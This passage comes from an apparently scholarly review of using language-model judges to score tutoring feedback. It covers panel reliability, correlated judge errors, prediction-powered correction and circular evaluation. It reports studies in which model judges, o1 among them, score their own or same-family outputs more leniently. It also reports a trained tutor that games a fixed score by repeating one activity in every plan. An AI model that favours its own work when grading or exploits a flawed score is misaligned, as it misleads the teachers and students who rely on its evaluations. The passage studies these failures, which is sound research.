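Song and colleagues also calculated the reliability of mixed panels. A panel of one human and two models was more reliable than a panel of three models on both stories and emails, and the difference was larger on emails. Oddly, on emails, a panel of one human and one model became less reliable when a second model was added.

The cause was the equal weighting of raters, which reduced the human's share from a half to a third when the second model joined. This can outweigh the benefit of an extra score. For example, suppose the true quality of hints has a variance of 1, a teacher's errors have a variance of 0.4, and each model's errors have a variance of 1. Suppose also that the models' errors correlate with one another at 0.6 but not with the teacher's.

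| Panel | Weights | Error variance | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher alone | 1 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Teacher and one model | 1/2, 1/2 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| Teacher and two models, by headcount | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Three models | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Teacher and two models, teacher keeps half | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Teacher and two models, best weights | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 0.27 | 0.79 |

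Under headcount weighting, adding a second model cancels the gain in reliability from the first. The second model's errors largely repeat the first's, so it removes little noise, and it takes weight from the most accurate rater. Similarly, in the real email scores, the student × task variance was 0.433 for models and 0.297 for humans, and adding models does not reduce it.

A panel can avoid this by fixing the teachers' share of the weight first and dividing the rest among the models. The best weights depend on error variances, which a school will rarely know in advance. Giving the teachers half is a reasonable start, and in this example it captures most of the benefit. But if a single model's error variance were above 1.2, giving it the other half would make the pair's score less reliable than the teacher's alone.

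Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, found more encouraging results with newer models. They had two to five people score 631 German responses by economics and medical students on 103 criteria, then replaced one person with a model and recalculated Krippendorff's alpha. The best of 523 prompt configurations across 15 models kept alpha the same or raised it on 91 criteria, but a school that picks a configuration in advance should expect a weaker result.

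### What repeated runs show

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) uses simulated data to show why agreement between repeated runs of the same model is a misleading measure of reliability. Repeating runs is an easy way to get more scores. The scores usually agree, and researchers often report this agreement as reliability. In the simulation, three models score 120 written requests by learners of English, with four wordings of the same rubric and five runs of each combination. Kishore chose the underlying variances, so the results illustrate the method and do not estimate how any real model behaves.

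Five runs of one model with one wording agreed almost perfectly, with a median alpha of 0.93. The generalizability coefficient for a single score was 0.74. Both figures come from the same variances: 1.089 for real differences between responses, 0.108 for variation between runs, and 0.278 for the ways in which models and wordings reordered the responses. A model's peculiar opinion of a response comes back on every run, so repeated runs count it as real:

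$$\frac{1.089 + 0.278}{1.089 + 0.278 + 0.108} = 0.93 \qquad\qquad \frac{1.089}{1.089 + 0.278 + 0.108} = 0.74$$

Averaging five runs of one model raised the reliability coefficient only to 0.78, because it reduced only the variance between runs (0.108). Averaging one run from each of three models gave 0.87. Averaging two models with two prompt wordings each gave 0.88 and needed four calls, one fewer than the five runs of a single model.

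Even a high coefficient across models doesn't establish accuracy, because anything the models agree on is counted as true, including a shared bias. Kishore built a bias into all three simulated models, which added about 0.23 points on a 0-to-5 scale for every 9.5 extra words in a response. The combined model score still passed the standard checks, correlating at 0.88 with the human average and having nearly the same mean. The bias appeared only when Kishore tested whether the gap between model and human scores grew with response length. A feedback panel could run the same test with the length of a hint, the amount of praise in it, or the number of questions the tutor asks and then answers.

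In *Learning-Aware Reliability Estimation for Tutor Skill Assessment Using Large Language Models*, Borchers, Thomas and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 to score how 985 college-student tutors said they would respond to students in difficult situations. The reliability of the open-ended answers was 0.733, meaning that tutors who did well on one half of the items tended to do well on the other half. Borchers and colleagues point out that this is separate from agreement with human scores.

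### Errors that raters share

Averaging removes errors only to the extent that they differ. If each of $n$ raters has errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair's errors correlate at $r$, the error variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)r\bigr]$$

Independent raters would have an error variance of $\sigma^2/n$. The panel is therefore worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

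independent raters. Three models whose errors correlate at 0.6 count as $3/2.2$, or about 1.4. Ten of them count as about 1.6, and no number would ever count as more than $1/0.6$, or 1.7.

A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for leading models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better chatbot response in each of 400 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark with a preferred response for each pair.

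| Panel | Models | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All six frontier models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Frontier and small models together | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT, Claude and Grok come from different companies, but their errors were more alike than those of the three Gemini models. The errors of GPT, Claude and Grok correlated at 0.60 on 300 pairs from a safety dataset. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found shared errors in a much larger set of models. Models from the same developer tended to make the same mistakes, and so did more accurate models.

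Some of this correlation may come from errors in the benchmark. When a reference verdict is wrong, every model that judges the pair correctly is marked wrong. If three models each misjudged 5% of pairs, independently of one another, and 3% of the reference verdicts were wrong, the models would appear to be about 92% accurate, as GPT, Claude and Grok did, and their errors would appear to correlate at 0.33. Hossain and colleagues tested this by reversing some verdicts at random, and the correlation barely changed, but they used the small models, whose many genuine errors would hide the effect. The true correlation for the leading models could be well below 0.56. The same problem would affect a study of scaffolding, where a reference score may record only one of two defensible views.

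### Panels of different models

Choosing models from different families does not necessarily prevent shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the reference for each item. On the main dataset, the models' errors correlated at 0.39, making their nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Human annotators' votes were equivalent to 5.8 independent ones on this dataset and at least 4.0 on the two others.

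On one dataset, the majority vote of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On the other two datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered little of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even when Kohli let the methods use the correct answers.

But if a school hasn't tested any models, using a few different ones gives it some protection against a bad choice. Kohli identified the best model by using the reference answers, which a school starting a new project doesn't have. The nine models averaged 67.5% on the main dataset, so the panel was 4.5 points better than a model picked at random would be on average. A school that has tested several models against its own teachers' scores can use the best one.

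Low correlation between raters also doesn't make a panel more reliable by itself, since random scores are uncorrelated with every other rater's but add no information. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, adding five weak models to six strong ones doubled the effective number of raters, but the larger panel's majority vote was still correct less often than the majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On the safety dataset, where the strong models had a much smaller advantage, the mixed panel was correct 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for those three. Mixing strong and weak models therefore seems most useful when the strong ones are not much better at the task.

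Studies of educational scoring differ on how closely models agree with each other. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) found a median quadratic weighted kappa of 0.53 between pairs of models scoring essays, only a little above the 0.48 between models and people. Models from the same family agreed more closely (0.63) than models from different families (0.52). In the Cambridge-led study by OpRaise, every pair of newer models had a kappa above 0.74, even though their agreement with official marks was far lower. Averaging the models' scores would have helped much more in the first study than in the second.

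A model that disagrees with the rest may also add less than it seems to. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports scores from GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude for school science materials. GPT-4o and Gemini gave the same score in 88 of 108 cases, while Claude matched each of them in about a third of cases and tended to score lower. If this panel took the median, Claude's score could not change the result in those 88 cases. If it took the mean, Claude would mainly lower the scores, and a statistical adjustment could remove that difference in severity.

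Unanimous scores from a panel of models are less reliable than they seem. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent raters of the same accuracy would almost never have all been wrong together. If teachers review the hints on which models disagree, they should therefore also spot-check some of those on which the models agree.

### Using model scores without trusting them

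A panel can benefit from a model's scores without treating them as equal to a teacher's. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gave its name to a method that uses a small set of human scores to correct the average of a large set of model scores. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the basic formula is the same as one survey statisticians published in 1976.

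Suppose a model scores 1,000 feedback responses and gives them a mean of 4.1 out of 5. Teachers and the model both score another 100 responses, drawn at random from the same source. On these, the model's mean is 4.2 and the teachers' is 3.6. The model's mean is 0.6 too high, so the corrected mean for the 1,000 responses is 4.1 − 0.6, or 3.5. This is slightly below the teachers' 3.6 because the model scored the 1,000 responses slightly lower, on average, than the 100.

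In general, with $f$ for the model's scores and $Y$ for the teachers', the estimate and its variance are

$$\hat\theta = \bar f_N + (\bar Y_n - \bar f_n) \qquad\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{Y-f}^2}{n}$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses that only the model scored, $n$ is the number that both the model and the teachers scored, and $\sigma_{Y-f}^2$ is the variance of the difference between their scores. The teachers' scores alone would give a variance of $\sigma_Y^2/n$. With 1,000 model scores the first term is tiny, so the gain depends on whether the differences vary less than the teachers' scores do. The correction completely removes a constant error, such as always scoring 0.6 too high, but a model that is right on average and wrong unpredictably on individual hints provides little help.

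It can even do harm. If the model's and teachers' scores have the same spread, this simple version beats the 100 teacher scores alone only when the two correlate above about 0.55. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the model's part of the estimate by a weight $\lambda$, which falls towards zero when the model is uninformative:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y_n + \lambda(\bar f_N - \bar f_n)$$

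At the best $\lambda$, the variance is $\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\left(1 - \rho^2\frac{N}{n+N}\right)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the model's scores and the teachers'. In the example, a correlation of 0.3 would make the 100 teacher scores as informative as 109, and a correlation of 0.7 would make them as informative as 180. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that, for large $N$, the share of human scores saved is roughly $\rho^2$.

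Published agreement figures suggest that adding a model would modestly reduce the number of human scores needed to rate feedback. In Gai and colleagues' study, the model and the teaching assistants had a rank correlation of 0.57, which would reduce that number by about a third. For programming feedback, o1's average kappa with the human raters was 0.34, which would reduce it by about an eighth if treated as a correlation. Both estimates are rough, but they are far smaller than the reduction a school might expect if it thinks of the model as a replacement for its teachers.

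Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that when the judging model is no better at the task than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The reductions in their experiments were even smaller. This limit is relevant to any school that uses one leading model to evaluate a tutor that runs on another.

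Comparing two tutors calls for a different correlation, between the model's and the humans' differences in score from one tutor to the other. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) worked out that when both tutors respond to the same inputs, the saving in human annotation is roughly the square of this correlation. Suppose a model can tell hard student mistakes from easy ones but cannot tell which of two hints on the same mistake is better. Its scores may correlate well with teachers' scores overall, because every tutor does worse on the hard mistakes, but using them to compare the tutors would save almost no human annotation.

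A simpler method needs no correction. The panel sorts all the responses by the model's score, divides them into ten equal groups, and has teachers score the same number from each. The result is the average of the teachers' scores alone. The model's scores are used only to make sure the sample includes good and bad responses in the right proportions. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tried this on existing human judgements of chatbot responses. Once they had sampled this way, the best fixed correction reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%. For most schools that is probably not worth the extra statistics, and parents and teachers can also understand the simpler method.

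Both methods depend on how the panel chooses which responses teachers score. If teachers score only the responses that look doubtful, the correction will be wrong for the rest. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the model's predictions must be independent of the data used for the correction. A panel that puts some of its 100 teacher-scored hints into the model's prompt as examples should leave them out of the correction, because the model will probably match teachers better on those hints than on new ones.

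The correction also applies only to the average. Subtracting 0.6 from every score would fix the mean, but the model might score most hints correctly and rate those that give away the answer two points too high. The correction is therefore adequate for a researcher who wants the average quality of a tutor's feedback, but it doesn't help a teacher decide whether to send a particular hint to a student.

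## What goes wrong when models grade model outputs

Teachers' scores on a sample can correct a model's average score, but a single correction is not enough if the model's error depends on who wrote the hint. Suppose the model scores teachers' hints 0.3 points too low and its own hints 0.5 points too high. Subtracting the same amount from every score would still leave its own hints 0.8 points too high relative to the teachers' hints. This error is a particular danger when an evaluation is circular, meaning that the system being tested helped produce the standard used to test it.

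Circularity can enter an evaluation of feedback in four ways:

1. A model scores feedback that it wrote.
2. A model scores feedback from a related model, such as another version from the same developer.
3. Developers train a tutor on a judge's scores, or use the scores to choose which feedback to keep, and then measure the result with the same judge.
4. Researchers check a judge against reference scores that the judge helped to make.

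One project can have all of these faults. A developer might have a model write eight versions of each hint, keep the one that the same model scores highest, and report those scores as evidence of quality. The developer might then defend the scores by showing that the model agrees with teachers' labels, even though the teachers made those labels by editing the model's.

### A model's scores for its own feedback

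In Chen and colleagues' study of programming feedback, o1 on average scored its own responses higher than the human raters did and the teaching assistants' responses lower than they did. General severity or leniency can't explain this, because either would have moved both averages in the same direction.

Compared with the human raters, o1 gave its own feedback higher scores for acknowledging what the student got right, identifying an issue, and concealing the answer. It scored the teaching assistants' feedback lower than the humans did for acknowledging what the student got right and for guidance.

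The human raters gave o1's feedback 8.50 out of 10, compared with an average of 7.91 for the nine human assistants. When o1 did the rating, it widened this lead but gave about the same score to the best assistant and one of the weakest, whom the human raters had scored far apart. Simply spreading scores out more than people do would not explain both results.

The extra credit o1 gave its own feedback for concealing the answer should worry a school most, and it could arise even if o1 didn't recognise its own writing. The instructions told o1 not to reveal the answer, so any leak in its feedback was one it had failed to avoid. Whatever led it to miss the leak while writing could lead it to miss the leak again while scoring. This doesn't apply to leaks in the assistants' feedback, which o1 didn't write.

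Two earlier studies that Chen and colleagues describe used the same arrangement. In one, by Koutcheme and co-authors, GPT-4 judged that 99% of its own programming feedback met all three criteria, compared with about 70% of GPT-3.5's. GPT-4's feedback may well have been better, but the researchers had checked GPT-4's judgements against experts' only on feedback from GPT-3.5, so they could not tell from this check whether GPT-4 overrated its own feedback.

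In the other paper, by Scarlatos and co-authors, GPT-4 wrote feedback on maths questions and was also the main rater. Its feedback scored almost perfectly on all five criteria and far higher than the teachers' on two. The researchers suspected that GPT-4's role as rater had inflated its results. The teachers also hadn't seen the criteria when they wrote their feedback, which would have put them at a disadvantage with any rater.

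### Self-preference and familiar wording

Giving one's own work a higher score is not a bias if the work is better. To separate the two, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a computer program can check, such as whether a text avoids commas or whether code passes a test. They looked only at criteria that an output failed, and counted how often a judge passed it anyway. Their measure for each judge is a ratio:

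$$R = \frac{\text{rate of false passes on the judge's own outputs}}{\text{average rate of false passes on unrelated models' outputs}}$$

A judge that is equally lenient to all models has a ratio of 1. On instructions such as avoiding commas, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. On code, GPT-5 had a ratio of about 20 even though it was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A judge can therefore be accurate overall and still miss its own mistakes. GPT-5's ratio may be high partly because the mistakes that remain in a model that codes well are subtle, although Pombal and colleagues still found self-preference when they controlled for difficulty.

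Self-preference also appeared on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by people, where it changed models' scores by up to 10 points. It was stronger on criteria that penalise a response than on those that reward it, and stronger on communication than on accuracy. Feedback rubrics often include both of the more vulnerable kinds of criteria, since they penalise giving away the answer and assess tone. But Llama 4 Maverick's ratio on HealthBench was 0.71, which means it passed its own failures less often than other models'.

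#### Judges from the same family

A model acting as a judge may also favour responses from other models in its family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of freely available models compare responses from all four. No judge was given its own responses, but some of those it compared came from another model in its family.

The obvious way to measure favouritism is to ask whether a Qwen judge prefers Qwen's responses to everyone else's. By that measure Qwen looked heavily biased, with a gap of 16 percentage points, and Yi looked fair, with a gap of about zero. But Qwen's responses were the strongest and Yi's the weakest, and all the judges tended to see them that way. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared different judges' verdicts on the same family:

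| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other three | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |

Support is the share of comparisons that a model family won, counting ties as half, and the differences are calculated from unrounded figures. Yi's judge was as biased as Qwen's, but the bias had been hidden because Yi's responses were weak. A school that tests several tutors should likewise check whether a tutor does better with its own family's judge than with other judges.

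One proposed cause is familiar wording. A language model assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, given the text before it, and models trained in similar ways assign high probability to similar text. In this experiment, the judges assigned text from their own family about twice the probability per piece that they assigned text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues added this measure to their statistical model, the association between family and support fell by 61%. That doesn't prove that familiarity causes the bias, because a response could be both more predictable and better. The four families are also now old, and their judges were unstable, changing the winner in 55% of pairs when the two responses swapped places.

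A judge may also favour the model that wrote its training data. In *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation*, Al Hannan, Garcia and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model to judge tutors, using 12,150 tutor responses that Claude Opus 4.7 had written and labelled. The judge ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6 last of four commercial tutors, with an average of 74%, compared with 80% to 83% for the others. This is evidence against strong favouritism, but there were no human scores to show whether Claude should have scored even lower. The design may have limited favouritism, because Claude wrote three good, three average and three poor responses for each conversation, so the judge could not learn to treat Claude's style as a sign of quality.

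#### Evidence that the bias is smaller

Some apparent self-preference is just uncertainty about which answer is right. Suppose a judge compares its own wrong answer with another model's right one and chooses its own 40% of the time. If it would choose a third model's wrong answer 36% of the time in the same comparison, only 4 of those 40 percentage points are favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four well-known studies and attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to this kind of uncertainty. Half of the results lost statistical significance.

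*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested self-preference on a task in which models chose from a list instead of writing. Ten recent models each chose sets of 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200, then scored all the sets without knowing which model had chosen them. Seven gave their own sets higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points on a seven-point scale, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's sets among the best. After the researchers controlled for the quality of the sets and the severity of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

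A bias returned when the prompt labeled who wrote a set. Judges scored a set about 0.4 points higher when it was labeled as their own than when the same set was labeled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. A feedback panel should therefore hide the writer's identity from model raters as well as from people.

If familiar wording is the main cause of self-preference, it makes sense that Chae and colleagues found no self-preference in choosing story ingredients, a task without familiar wording. But that task differs from writing feedback in many other ways, so their result cannot settle the question for prose. Feedback has a recognisable style, which remains even when the writer's name is hidden.

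### Measuring the bias on a feedback panel

A panel that has human and model scores for both kinds of feedback can separate favouritism from severity with two subtractions. It takes the model rater's average minus the humans' average for model-written feedback, then subtracts the same difference for human-written feedback:

$$\Delta = (M_m - H_m) - (M_h - H_h)$$

$M$ is the model rater's average score out of 10, and $H$ is the human raters' average on the same scale. The subscripts $m$ and $h$ refer to model-written and human-written feedback. The averages in this table are invented.

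| Rater | Feedback by model A | Feedback by model B | Feedback by teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8.2 | 7.7 | 6.9 |
| Model B | 7.9 | 8.0 | 6.9 |
| Human raters | 7.6 | 7.4 | 7.1 |

Model A scores its own feedback 0.6 above the humans' scores and the teachers' feedback 0.2 below them, so $\Delta$ is 0.6 − (−0.2), or 0.8. If A scored everything one point lower, it would give its own feedback 7.2, which is less than the humans gave it, but $\Delta$ would still be 0.8. A model can therefore score its own feedback lower than humans do and still be biased towards it over teachers' feedback.

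Model A scores model B's feedback 0.3 points higher than the human raters do, so the same calculation gives B's feedback an advantage of 0.5, compared with 0.8 for A's own. A seems to favour model-written feedback in general by 0.5 points and its own by another 0.3. Using B to judge A's feedback would remove only the extra 0.3, leaving teachers at a disadvantage of 0.5.

Using model B as a rater would also bias a comparison of the two models in B's favor. The human raters scored A 0.2 points higher than B. Model A's scores give the same order but widen the gap to 0.5, while model B's scores put B ahead by 0.1.

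Separating these effects takes many responses. If the gap between the model's and the humans' scores has a standard deviation of 2 points across responses, then 100 responses from each source give $\Delta$ a margin of error of about ±0.55. That is enough to detect a bias of 0.8, but detecting an extra 0.3 for the model's own writing would take about 340 responses from each source.

### If the model is right

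$\Delta$ measures disagreement between a model and people, and it would be the same if the people were the biased ones. Chen and colleagues' blind raters might have reacted to each response's style. o1's feedback averaged 61 words and the assistants' 35. A human rater who found the longer responses tiresome could have marked them down for reasons unrelated to the rubric, and the higher scores o1 gave would then have been fairer. The humans preferred o1's feedback overall, so they can't have been strongly prejudiced against it, but a mild prejudice could have reduced its lead.

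Researchers can test whether style explains a model rater's extra points for model-written hints by rewriting the teacher's hints in the model's style and the model's hints in the teacher's style, keeping the content of each. If the extra points follow the style, the rater is rewarding familiar or polished wording. If they follow the content, the rater and the human raters disagree about what makes good help, and the model might be right. A person has to check that the rewriting hasn't changed the help, because one added word can give away an answer.

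If judges from other model families rate o1's feedback as highly as o1 does, then bias toward its own writing doesn't explain o1's high ratings. However, models from different developers often make the same errors, so their agreement doesn't prove the human raters wrong. A judge from another family can also be worse at the task. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Stahl and co-authors in which Mistral and Llama 2 rated essay feedback written by Mistral. Mistral's ratings had an average correlation of 0.37 with people's, while Llama 2's had almost none.

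Researchers can test a model rater for bias without relying on its scores or the human raters' scores by planting faults in the hints. They could add the same answer leak to fifty of the model's own hints and fifty of the teachers', then count how many leaks the model misses in each set. If it misses 20 in its own hints and 8 in the teachers', it is biased when judging whether hints conceal the answer, regardless of the human scores. If it misses equally few in both sets, the researchers should examine the human scores more closely. Pombal and colleagues apply the same logic by using criteria that a program can check. The method works for leaks and factual errors, but it can't determine whether a hint leaves the right amount of work for a particular student.

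### Training a tutor on a judge's scores

A tutor model can adapt to the model that judges it, even when the two are unrelated. In the 2025 study that Chen and colleagues describe, Scarlatos and co-authors trained a small Llama model to tutor by showing it better and worse versions of a tutor's next turn. They determined which version was better using GPT-4o's rating against a rubric and another model's prediction of whether the student would answer correctly.

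After training, the small tutor matched GPT-4o on the rubric scores and beat it on predicted correctness. But training had aimed to raise these same scores, so the gains show that the training worked, not necessarily that the tutoring improved. The independent evidence also favoured the trained tutor, but it came from two people who barely agreed with each other.

#### When the score rose and the teaching got worse

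*The learner who does not learn* (Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz, October 2026) shows how far a score can drift from the quality it is supposed to measure. In the experiment, a tutor planned five learning activities for a student described in a short story. For each activity, the tutor chose one of four options on each of five matters, such as how difficult the content should be and how much support to give. Tables based on theories of learning gave each choice a value between −1 and +1 for that kind of student, and the plan's score was the average of its 25 values.

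The researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro write plans for 2,000 invented students. They then used 589 of the cases to train an open model, Qwen3-32B, to make the highest-scoring choices. For 30 students whose original plans had scored especially low, 31 people with education degrees rated Gemini's plans and then the trained model's, without knowing how the plans had changed.

| Plans | Score before | Score after | Educators' rating before | Educators' rating after |
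|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 plans replaced by the trained model's | +0.05 | +0.42 | 4.46 | 3.03 |
| 8 plans left unchanged | +0.59 | +0.59 | 4.39 | 4.51 |

The ratings are out of 5. The change of model probably doesn't explain the fall, because the untrained Qwen model's plans for these 30 students had about the same score and variety as Gemini's. However, no educators rated the untrained Qwen model's plans.

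The cause of the higher score is simple arithmetic. If $s(a_k, c)$ is the value of activity $k$ for a student with characteristics $c$, the plan's score is

$$S = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} s(a_k, c)$$

The student's characteristics stay the same throughout the plan, so the best first activity is also the best at every later step, and repeating it five times earns the highest possible score. After training, the model did this in every plan, including those for 200 students it had not seen. On one of the five matters, it gave all 200 the same kind of task.

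Two people coded the educators' comments on the new plans' weakest aspect and found complaints about repetition in 19% to 25% of them. Raters who complained about repetition gave the new plans an average rating of 2.2, compared with 3.2 from other raters.

The repetition may not explain the whole fall in the ratings, because the trained model also explained its choices with stock phrases from its training data, and these hardly mentioned the student. Even before training, the score had no clear relationship with the educators' ratings, although most plans received a 4 or 5, which would have made a relationship hard to detect. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that training can exploit a flaw in a score, but weaker evidence that this happens to scores that teachers would otherwise endorse.

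The score came from fixed tables, not a language model, but a model that scores each hint separately and averages the results has the same flaw. A tutor trained on those averages could learn one pattern of praise, question and encouragement and repeat it in every turn. Even a rater that scored single hints perfectly would reward this. A rater who reads the whole conversation could penalise the repetition, but only if the rubric covers it.

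Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz made the score more realistic by recalculating it as if the student learned during the plan, so that the best activity changed along the way. This reduced the repetitive plans' advantage over the originals from 0.37 to 0.07, but the originals still didn't score higher.

#### Choosing the best of several drafts

Using a judge to select feedback is less drastic than training a tutor on the judge's scores, because the tutor's way of writing doesn't change. In *FeedEval* (Chu, Kim and Yi, 2026), GPT-5.1 wrote eight pieces of feedback on each aspect of an essay, and trained judges selected the best. The judges' scores for the selected feedback will still be too high. Suppose that true quality and the judge's errors are independent, normally distributed and contribute equally to the variation in scores. On average, the top score of eight will be 1.42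 standard deviations above the mean, but the true quality of that feedback will be only half as far above, at 0.71, because the judge's error usually raised the winning score.

If the same judge scores the winner again, it will probably repeat the error, and its scores will show an improvement twice as large as the real one. Scores from a fresh rater with unrelated errors would, on average, show the real improvement. Chu and colleagues followed this principle. They had education experts check the judges' preferences and tested whether the selected feedback led to better revisions, though small language models stood in for the students. To write the feedback for the expert check, they used GPT-5.1 instead of GPT-4o, which had helped create training data for one judge. That judge therefore didn't score feedback from the same model that helped create its training data, but both models come from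 the same developer.

Qian, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DeanLLM*, describe a reviewer that can reject feedback, ask for another draft and choose between drafts before a student sees anything. They trained the reviewer, a version of GPT-4.1, on human scores, and it matched experts' judgements 79.8% of the time. They also used it to compare ten commercial models. That can be reasonable for unfiltered feedback, but a school shouldn't use such a reviewer to compare two tutors if the reviewer has already filtered the feedback of only one, because the responses it rates worst would be missing from that tutor's feedback.

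### Reference scores that include the judge

A model's own vote can inflate its agreement with a majority verdict, and the same happens when the reference score is an average. Suppose four raters score the same hints, and their scores have the same spread $\sigma$ but are completely unrelated to one another. Each rater contributes a quarter of the average, so the covariance between one rater and the average is $\sigma^2/4$. The average has a standard deviation of $\sigma/2$. The correlation between them is

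$$\frac{\sigma^2/4}{\sigma \times \sigma/2} = 0.5$$

A model that scored at random would seem to agree moderately well with the panel because the panel's average includes the model's own scores, even though its true agreement with the other three raters would be zero. If those three correlated with one another at 0.5, their shared judgement would make up more of the average, and the random model's correlation with it would fall to $1/\sqrt{7}$, or 0.38.

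Leave-one-out comparison solves this by comparing a rater's scores with the average of the other raters' scores. The comparison is fair only if it treats the model and the humans the same way. The table shows the results for three teachers and a model that are all equally good, so that every pair correlates at 0.5.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model with the average of all four raters | 0.79 |
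| A teacher with the average of the three teachers, including her own scores | 0.82 |
| The model with the average of the three teachers | 0.61 |
| A teacher with the average of the other two teachers | 0.58 |
| The model with the average of the same two teachers | 0.58 |

Only the last two rows compare the model and teachers on the same basis. Reporting 0.82 for teachers and 0.61 for the model would make the model look much worse than a teacher, while reporting 0.58 for teachers and 0.79 for the model would make it look much better. The third row shows a small advantage because an average of three teachers is less noisy than an average of two. The alternative annotator test avoids these problems by comparing the model and the left-out person with the same remaining people.

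Real benchmarks show signs of this problem. HealthBench had no correct verdicts to compare against, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges as the reference. One of the five, Qwen 3 235B, matched it 94% of the time, while GPT-5, which had no vote, matched it 86% of the time. On code, where tests decided what was correct, GPT-5 was right 97% of the time and Qwen only 65%. Having a vote must have helped Qwen on HealthBench, though it may also be better than GPT-5 at judging medical advice, which is a different skill from judging code. Pombal and colleagues point out that such a reference also makes self-preference look smaller than it is, because it includes some of the judges' biases.

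Training labels can raise the same doubt. Al Hannan and colleagues report that their judge's accuracy at recognising whether a tutor had identified a mistake rose from 85% to 96% after they added the data from Claude. The accuracies before the addition all correspond to whole numbers of correct responses out of 333, but those after it do not, so the test set seems to have changed. If the new test set included responses that Claude had labelled, part of the improvement reflects closer agreement with Claude rather than with people.

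Leaving the model's scores out of the reference doesn't make it independent if the human raters saw them before giving their own. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested an automated judge of teaching videos. Its average error was 0.55 points against a reference that took its comments into account, but 0.85 against blind human scores. A GPT-based version of the system had errors of 1.00 and 0.87, so the two were about equally accurate against the blind scores. The only reliable protection is to collect human scores before anyone sees the model's.

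### When circularity changes a ranking

A judge's bias towards one kind of feedback, such as leniency about scaffolding, does not distort a comparison between two tutors if it affects both equally. Equal bias is likely when a developer compares two sets of instructions for the same model, but less likely if one set tells the model to write short, blunt comments like a busy teacher's. If the bias favours the better tutor, the judge will still rank the two correctly but will exaggerate the difference between them.

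The ranking reverses when the bias favours the weaker tutor by more than the true difference. In Chen and colleagues' study, people rated only two teaching assistants above o1, with averages of 8.67 and 9.63 compared with o1's 8.50. A bias of 0.2 points towards o1 would put it ahead of the first, but overtaking the second would take more than 1.1 points.

Close contests are therefore the most vulnerable to this bias, and they are common when schools choose between leading models. Awuni and colleagues found that putting a model from one candidate's family on the judging panel changed 18.5% of outcomes, compared with a panel balanced between families. Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points higher on HealthBench than a group of judges did, a difference that could easily exceed the gap between two good tutors.

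A model judge's results can correlate closely with human preferences and still overstate how much better one system is than another. *DeepTutor* (2026) tested a tutoring system against a simpler one by having people compare anonymous outputs from 45 sessions. Across ten measures of quality, the system's win rates with people and with a model judge had a correlation of 0.82, so they tended to be high and low on the same measures. But the correlation doesn't show whether the judge raised the system's win rate on every measure. To rule that out, readers also need to compare the system's average win rate with people and with the judge.

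## Whether teachers keep their own judgement beside a model

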